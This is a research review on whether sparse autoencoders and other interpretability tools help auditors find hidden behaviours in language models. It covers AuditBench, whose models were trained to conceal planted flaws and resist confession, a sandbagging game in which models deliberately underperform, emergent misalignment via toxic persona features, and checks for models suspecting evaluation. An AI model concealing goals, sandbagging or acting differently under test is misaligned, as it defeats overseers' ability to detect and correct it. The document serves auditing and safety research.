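According to a forum post by Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents at first confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. To stop this, the researchers collected confessions from a Claude model instructed to play PRISM-4, and had a language model rewrite them to remove anything revealing. They trained half of the AuditBench models on the rewritten answers, and the other half with a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions. Afterwards, models of both kinds confessed on only 1% to 2% of prompts.

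The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers tested 13 set-ups, most of which added one more tool. Each overall success rate is based on 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of an answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes what a user might say. With text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the agent.

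| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three black-box tools helped only when something else wrote many prompts. Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the lighter concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger one. These results may reflect how the flaw was planted as much as how well the tool works. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw is likely to write something similar when it continues raw text, but a flaw that arose some other way might leave no such documents to reproduce.

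Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The same was true of the logit lens, which reads off the words a model favours partway through its layers. Together, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the lighter concealment training. The strongest tools were activation oracles and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. On models trained on conversations, the white-box tools made almost no difference on average.

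### What the agent saw

The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed report based on questions it couldn't choose. The researchers asked each model 50 generic questions and passed its activations at layer 50 through an SAE that Goodfire had published for the original Llama. They kept the 50 strongest features on each token and had Claude Haiku remove the ones that described syntax. They then dropped every token whose remaining features had no common theme, and gave the agent descriptions of the features on the tokens that were left.

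A model that praises only Anthropic researchers is unlikely to show this when it answers a generic question. The filter for common themes removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a revealing feature that is active among unrelated ones. Ranking features by strength is also doubtful, because many of the strongest would probably be just as strong in the original Llama.

Comparing each feature's value with its value in the original model would have drawn attention to what the training changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite some evidence that this helps. An agent from Julian Minder and colleagues used activation differences to infer what a model's fine-tuning was about, and it did significantly better than agents that relied on prompting. Auditors can make this comparison only if they have access to an earlier version of the model.

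The scaffolded tools also got help that the SAE tool didn't. The agent could pass them a hint about what to test, and one batch of 100 answers could give it up to 12,800 tokens of new evidence without using any of its budget. Nobody tried the obvious equivalent for SAEs, in which a language model writes prompts to fit the agent's hint and the agent sees which features those prompts activate. The researchers did tune the SAE's filters on 12 of the models, and they say that raw white-box outputs were too long and noisy for the agent to use directly.

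The SAE helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. The figures differ between versions of the paper. In one, the agent never found the behaviour without the SAE and found it in 3 of 16 runs with it. In the other, the SAE raised the count from 1 to 8. With only 16 runs, a true success rate of one in three could easily produce either 3 or 8 successes.

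In both versions, other tools did much better on the same model. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs in the first version, and scaffolded user sampling succeeded in all 16. In the second version, other tools succeeded in as many as 14 and 15 runs. The SAE did better than chat alone, but an auditor who already had one of the better tools would have gained little from it.

### Why evidence didn't become findings

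Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence without improving the agent's success rate. They offer three explanations.

Agents didn't use good tools enough. They typically tried user sampling 5 to 10 times and then returned to ordinary chat, even when told to use the tool often. Underuse can't explain much of the SAE's weakness, because asking for its report again would have returned the same one.

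Noisy tools also distracted the agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported problems they didn't have, and the agents did worse with this tool than with no tool because they spent their time on these false leads. A long list of feature descriptions could similarly waste their time, since most of the features are unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

The remaining explanation is that recognising evidence for a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. For example, one agent never checked for hardcoded answers, although the SAE had given it a good clue. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve.

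The gap may also be smaller than it looks. To measure how much evidence each tool produced, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tool's output and the true behaviour, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Because the prompt included the true behaviour, hindsight bias may inflate the result. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the model to reject clues that an auditor would probably overlook. They also ran a stricter check in which they gave Claude Haiku only the tool's output and had it guess the behaviour.

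### A flaw that the researchers hadn't planted

AuditBench also found an unintended behaviour. The researchers had a language model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and look for odd behaviour that hadn't been planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, it found that some models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. Nearly all of the affected models had received the stronger concealment training. The cause was a bug in that training data, in which about 11% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been.

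The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged answers to a set of test prompts fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. This is a more realistic example of auditing than the planted behaviours, because the researchers didn't know beforehand that anything was wrong. They found the problem by having a language model read a lot of text. An SAE might also have found it, for example through a feature for the start of a user's message that fired in the wrong place, but nobody tested this.

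### Should the result change anyone's mind?

A commenter on the forum post by Sheshadri and colleagues was surprised that white-box tools hadn't done better. The concealment training taught the models to resist prompts that try to extract a confession, so it should have made black-box tools less effective while leaving the activations readable. But the white-box tools also lost much of their value. The commenter had thought this very unlikely, and counted it as meaningful evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits.

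Another commenter agreed, but thought the result applied mainly to the best current methods, not to everything that might be done with a model's activations. On this view, researchers have made less progress than hoped. That seems fair for SAEs in particular, since AuditBench tested only one way of presenting their features, on a single base model.

However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that the planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that arise more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations. A white-box tool that barely helps find planted behaviours could do even worse on a real problem.

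### Secrets and deliberate failure

Tools that read activations seem well suited to models that hide a single fact. In tests on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word models, SAE features led to the right word about half the time, though other tools did better. Karvonen and colleagues explain in their CHIVE paper why these secrets are easy to find. An investigator can look at the marker that opens the model's turn, list the concepts active there, and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation, which can reveal the secret.

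SAEs have the best chance of helping auditors with problems that black-box tools can't detect. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, may be one. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access failed to identify the dishonest models in a game about sandbagging. The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort.

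The researchers tried SAE features afterwards. In Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, a feature described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong was significantly more active on tests of ability than on ordinary chat. The contrast was clearest when they compared Cedar with a password-unlocked copy and with the original Llama. Another model gave similar results. The researchers say the auditors might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging, but are largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

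Their doubts seem justified, because they already knew which models were sandbagging when they looked for related features. Someone who didn't know might have concluded that Cedar was merely unsure of its answers. A real auditor also wouldn't have an unlocked copy for comparison, although they might have the original Llama. A better test would ask people who don't know which models are dishonest to identify them from their features.

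### Behaviour that nobody planted

All of these games rely on behaviours trained into a model, but CHIVE, the test based on prompt edits, uses ones that occurred naturally. Karvonen and colleagues ran Gemma 3 27B on 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find what caused them.

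The researchers turned the most informative edits into claims about whether the behaviour would change. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that another agent couldn't reproduce. Another language model then judged the remaining 1,294 claims about Gemma, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools.

The SAE tool was more flexible than the one in AuditBench. The predictor could make up to five requests. In each, it could choose up to 32 tokens of the conversation and see the 15 most active features on each token, with their Neuronpedia descriptions. It could read up to 2,400 feature descriptions this way before answering. The table gives the AUC for three different predictors.

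| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers tried to change this by varying the number of requests and tokens, rewriting the instructions by hand, and leaving Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. With Opus as the predictor, the SAE's effect on the AUC stayed between −0.005 and +0.004. They got the same result on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and on a model that reasons before answering.

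The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the SAE, Opus changed its answer on 13% of the claims where the edit had an effect and 8% of those where it had none. In both groups, roughly three quarters of the changes were towards predicting no effect, which helped when the edit had no effect and hurt when it had one. By a rough calculation from these percentages, Opus got about 25 fewer of the 1,294 answers right with the SAE than without it.

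One reason is that the tools describe what is present in an activation but not what causes what. Karvonen and colleagues tested this for the natural-language autoencoder, whose output is easiest to read. Its output explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 0.6% of the claims where one existed. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they apparently repeated what a careful reader could already see in the conversation.

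In one example, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", although the user hadn't mentioned any channel. The name appeared only as the default value in the description of a different tool, and when the researchers changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma itself and predicted that the edit wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had correctly traced the name to the other tool's description.

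In another example, the autoencoder helped. Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot had to answer in natural language, which might seem to make the mistake obvious. But the descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that can write from those that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder wouldn't correct the mistake.

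### What CHIVE leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors to read Gemma's activations but not to change them. Changing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations could come close to doing so, so the restriction makes the test fair. But it also rules out one of the main uses of an SAE. Researchers usually test whether a feature matters by steering with it or switching it off, and the rhyme-planning study depended on this.

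The task is also a proxy for the real one. Anyone who can run Gemma can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues accept this. They argue that interpretability tools are most valuable when there is no other way to check their answers, but that researchers can measure a tool's reliability only on questions they can check. If a tool fails on those questions, people have less reason to trust it on the others.

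This argument is reasonable, but it assumes the two kinds of question are alike. In CHIVE, the cause of each behaviour is in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. Activations are therefore less likely to add anything than they would be if the cause were missing from the text, as an unstated suspicion would be. The test's filters may widen this difference, because they keep only behaviours that have a concrete cause and occur in at least 30% of answers.

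A separate experiment suggests that, for ordinary behaviour, the missing information may also be hard for a model to get from its own activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted just as well as the model predicting itself, so there was no sign that the model was using access to its own activations.

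Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier audits, in which they say all three types of tool gave a clear benefit. This is overstated for SAEs, which gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench, one of the studies they cite. The contrast is better supported for activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is still plausible. A planted behaviour, like a secret word, leaves a concept in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour usually does belong there and so doesn't stand out.

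CHIVE also didn't test whether SAEs are useful for spotting odd behaviour in the first place. Opus did this by reading answers, and this step took the researchers more manual work than any other part of the project. Given only written criteria, Opus picked dull and repetitive cases, so the researchers collected 185 examples of good choices to guide it. Someone could rerun this step with SAE features, for example by flagging answers that activate unusual combinations of them, and count how many new behaviours pass the later checks.

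### What developers have used the tools for

Developers also use these tools on language models they are about to release, in which nobody has planted a hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, was reasoning about how its answers would be graded, or had negative emotions that it didn't express.

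These questions are important, but an auditor would have them in mind before starting. Karvonen and colleagues say that in such cases the tool supports an existing hypothesis instead of generating a new one. This is closer to Marks's idea of a known concept that nobody can label than to discovering an unknown one. There is no list of correct answers to check the tools against, and Anthropic mostly presented the examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

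Karvonen and colleagues know of only a few public cases in which an interpretability tool supplied a new hypothesis about a real model. The best known are the natural-language autoencoder cases, and language models could usually guess the causes in those. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always produce roughly the right explanation for an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, auditors need tools for choosing among guesses more than tools for producing them, and the SAE did not help with choosing in CHIVE.

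OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the most prominent example of a developer using SAEs to explain a real problem. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) compared SAE features before and after such training. Several features that changed represented characters with bad intentions. One of these, a toxic persona, influenced the bad behaviour most and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

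The SAE gave researchers a possible explanation for misbehaviour that people had already seen in the models' answers. The explanation was that the training makes the model act like a kind of character it had learned about earlier, and the researchers could test this by steering with the feature. This goes well beyond matching a description to example texts. It is less clear whether they needed an SAE to think of the explanation. A language model might have proposed that a model trained to write harmful code had taken on the role of a villain, and difference-in-means might then have found a similar direction by comparing good and bad answers.

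## Does failure on known concepts predict failure on unknown ones?

SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering known concepts, and they gave auditors little help. The same weaknesses in the dictionaries could explain both results. But someone exploring a dataset needs only a good hint, which a feature can provide even if it is a bad detector. Whether a poor score on known concepts predicts failure at discovery therefore depends on what caused the poor score.

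### Missing concepts and unreliable features

If a dictionary has no feature or group of features that fires on a concept, nobody will discover the concept by reading the dictionary. A dictionary that fails a test on a known concept for this reason will also fail to reveal that concept to someone who isn't looking for it. About 40% of London's boroughs had no feature in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, and those boroughs were as hard to find by browsing the features as by testing for them.

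An unreliable feature does less damage. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of the texts that contain its concept and on no others. It is a poor detector, since it misses 70% of cases. But if a dataset has 20 such texts, and the feature's misses are independent of one another, the chance that it fires at least once is

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Once somebody has seen the feature and guessed the concept, they can label every text directly, and the misses no longer matter.

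One firing is rarely enough to guess a concept from, though. The chance that the feature fires on at least five of the 20 texts is about 76%. The feature also has to rank high enough for somebody to look at it. If it fires on 30% of its cases, it has 30% as much data behind it as a perfect feature, so its lead over chance, measured in standard errors, is only √0.3, or about 0.55, times as large. If a perfect feature would be 8 standard errors above chance, this one would be 4.4 above. That passes the threshold of about 4.1 for a dictionary of 1,000 features, but not the 5.45 needed for a million.

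The 99.9% figure depends most on assuming independence. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature worked almost perfectly in English and didn't respond to the French text at all. Its chance of firing at least once in a collection of French texts is close to zero, whether the collection has 20 texts or 2,000. So we need to know whether features miss cases at random or miss whole categories.

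### Features with holes

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. They sampled features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of 1,347 features with high auto-interpretation scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. These failures don't seem to come from poorly matched texts. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

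This is fairly good news for SAEs, but the test was lenient. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their examples. In the million-feature dictionaries, these filters removed 79% of the features, including the rare ones that might matter most to someone looking for the unexpected. The new texts also imitated texts on which the feature already fires. For the "living room" feature, the language model would have seen English examples and written English texts, so the feature could have scored 100%.

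Feature absorption, where a specific feature silences a general one, produces exactly the kind of hole that this test can overlook. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that the training loss encourages it. Let s be the direction for words that start with S, and t the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + t. Two separate features, each with a value of 1, reconstruct it perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature with the direction s + t also reconstructs it perfectly, but the penalty is only

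‖s + t‖ = √2 ≈ 1.41

Since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty on every occurrence by encoding the S in the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature at zero.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, appeared only with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

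The real "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary, in which the general feature for words starting with S has an F1 score of 0.81. On "short", a different feature fires instead, and its direction has a small S component. After the researchers removed that component, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

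Nobody seems to have tested how much absorption hurts discovery. Suppose a general feature for dangerous requests doesn't activate on requests about explosives because a feature for explosives has absorbed it. Someone comparing two models would see a list of subjects, such as explosives and poisons, and would have to infer what they have in common. Kempf and colleagues found that hypotheses from SAEs were less abstract than those from a language model. Absorption could explain this, but so could SAE features responding to individual tokens.

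Splitting is less serious. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A probe that uses both features detects the letter about as well as one good feature would, and a person can easily see that they belong together. Splitting hurts discovery by lowering each feature's rank. If the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary split their cases equally, each would be only 30% as many standard errors above chance as a single feature covering all the cases. A concept 8 standard errors above chance would then appear as eleven weak results of about 2.4 each.

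A wrong description probably harms discovery more than detection. The AxBench results showed that a user with labels can ignore a bad description and still find a good feature. Someone searching for unknown concepts has no labels for them, so they depend on the description and the example texts. If the description is wrong, it will fail verification, and they will miss the real concept.

### A different dictionary every time

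Whether an SAE misses a feature can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

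Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 33,000. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries had less in common.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore hold about 100,000 features unique to one of them, three times as many features as a single dictionary contains. Some are meaningful. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Its partner in a second dictionary fired on unrelated word fragments. But most unmatched features had average or poor descriptions in at least one of the two dictionaries.

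The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which weakens any conclusion from a single dictionary. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the Gemma results on known concepts may share gaps that another seed would have filled. Someone searching for unknown concepts can train several SAEs and use the differences between them to discover more, but they then have more features to read and more tests to correct for.

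Later work suggests that the instability is less damaging than the 30% implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they weren't pure noise, because different SAEs often found the same small region of activation space and divided it up differently. For instance, two dictionaries might find the same plane but choose different pairs of directions in it, so someone exploring the model could get different descriptions of the same structure.

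Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also co-wrote the position paper on discovering unknowns, give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They prove that if activations are sums of a few basic features, a well-trained SAE of limited size recovers the most common ones first, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a counterpart in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

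The researchers also found that a feature lost through splitting can come back. The best feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let more features be active in the smaller dictionaries, so at least some splitting may come from too strict a limit on active features.

These results conflict with Paulo and Belrose less than they seem to. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains mostly common concepts, and both studies found that the rarest features were the least likely to reappear. In addition, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied embeddings of whole texts, while Paulo and Belrose studied activations for single tokens.

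### Rare concepts and the choice of benchmark

If SAEs learn common concepts first, a benchmark's result depends on how many of its concepts are common. Suppose a dictionary has features for 90% of common concepts and 20% of rare ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the concepts are common, its coverage is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

On a set of unknown concepts where 80% are rare, it is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

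These numbers are invented, but they show that a good score on known concepts can overstate how much a dictionary would help with unknown ones. The benchmark can also favour the dictionary that would help less with unknown concepts.

| | Common concepts | Rare concepts | Benchmark (80% common) | Unknown concepts (80% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 34% |
| Dictionary B | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |

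Dictionary A wins the benchmark by 4 points and would find far fewer of the unknown concepts.

Not every set of unknowns is mostly rare. Surprise is a common feature of headlines, but people hadn't checked whether it predicts clicks. The calculation applies better to a model's unnoticed behaviours, because people would probably have already noticed a frequent one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used synthetic data to measure the effect of concept frequency. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to represent concepts, and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the correct number of active features, which nobody can ensure with a real model. In the more realistic version, some concepts appeared in one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000.

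Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, and nearly all the directions they recovered belonged to the most frequent concepts. An SAE can miss most concepts and still reconstruct this much because some concepts appear much more often than others. An SAE that recovered the most frequent 9% of these concepts would cover about 59% of all concept appearances, and one that recovered the most frequent 43% would cover about 99%.

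Packing 32 concepts into every dimension made the exercise harder than it needed to be, but it was also easier than the real problem because the concepts occurred independently, which real concepts don't. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every concept the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none, which shows that the information needed to recover them was present. But TopK had no such advantage on a real language model, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many of Gemma's or Claude's concepts an SAE recovers. The bias towards frequent concepts is the more useful finding, because it agrees with the theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg.

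### Scores that random dictionaries can reach

Both low and high scores on known concepts are ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the weights kept at or near random values. In one version, the features' directions stayed random, and the SAE learned only when each feature should fire. In another, the directions could move slightly but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the weights that determine when a feature fires stayed random, apart from a threshold.

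The table gives averages over three seeds for one SAE design. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a known concept, and guessing gets 0.5. The editing test replaces one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about that subject stay the same.

| SAE on Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
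|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions nearly random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Firing patterns random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, because no single baseline does so on both probing and editing. The 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different versions of the baseline. Across two language models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

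The "nearly random" directions can also have a large learned part. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point, it can be written as 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so the learned part can point almost exactly at that concept. The whole direction could then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, which may be enough for editing.

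The version with random firing patterns is a better test of luck. On the probing task, its lead over guessing was about 62% of the trained SAE's. With 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so much of a probing score may come from the size of the dictionary. Chance would also help a random dictionary find features that predict clicks on headlines. Movva and colleagues came close to checking this by running their method without an SAE. They got at least a third fewer significant findings, so training did add something in that case.

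Auto-interpretation scores have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. The randomized models can't do anything useful with language, yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, their SAE features had auto-interpretation scores similar to those from the real models. In a control that kept a real model's weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. The features from the randomized models therefore probably reflected regularities in the text that a random network preserves.

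Features from random models tended to fire on one token or a few, while features from the real models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Counting words would give someone exploring a dataset of texts most of what a single-token feature offers. If researchers use such features to study a model, they might mistake a fact about the text for something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

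Averages across a dictionary can also hide weaknesses in its strongest features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to each activation were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they made up more than 30%. A tool that shows users the strongest features, as AuditBench's did, may therefore show them some of the least interpretable ones.

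### The missing comparison

One could hope that good dictionaries are simply good at everything, so that a score on one task would predict the others. The closest evidence is about two other qualities. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an auto-interpretation score and an AxBench steering score, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

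τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for some of the least sparse, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features most effective for steering.

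This study can't show whether failure on known concepts predicts failure on unknown ones, because it compares steering, a known-concept task, with auto-interpretation scores, which don't measure discovery. It does show that two reasonable measures of the same dictionaries can agree only weakly.

None of these studies, nor AxBench, HypotheSAEs or AuditBench, reports both known-task scores and discovery scores for the same set of SAEs. Researchers could get both by taking a collection like the one Wang and colleagues trained, measuring each SAE's probing accuracy, then using each SAE to generate hypotheses about the same texts and counting how many are confirmed on new data.

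The collection of SAEs would have to be large, because a correlation of 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance in a small study. If scores on known tasks and discovery were unrelated, the standard error of Kendall's τ would be about 0.25 with 10 SAEs, 0.13 with 30 and 0.07 with 90. Including partly random dictionaries would also help, by widening the range of quality and showing how many verified findings a random dictionary produces. A strong correlation would let researchers choose an SAE for discovery using known tasks, which are easier to run, but it wouldn't show whether the best SAE finds more than a language model that reads the texts.
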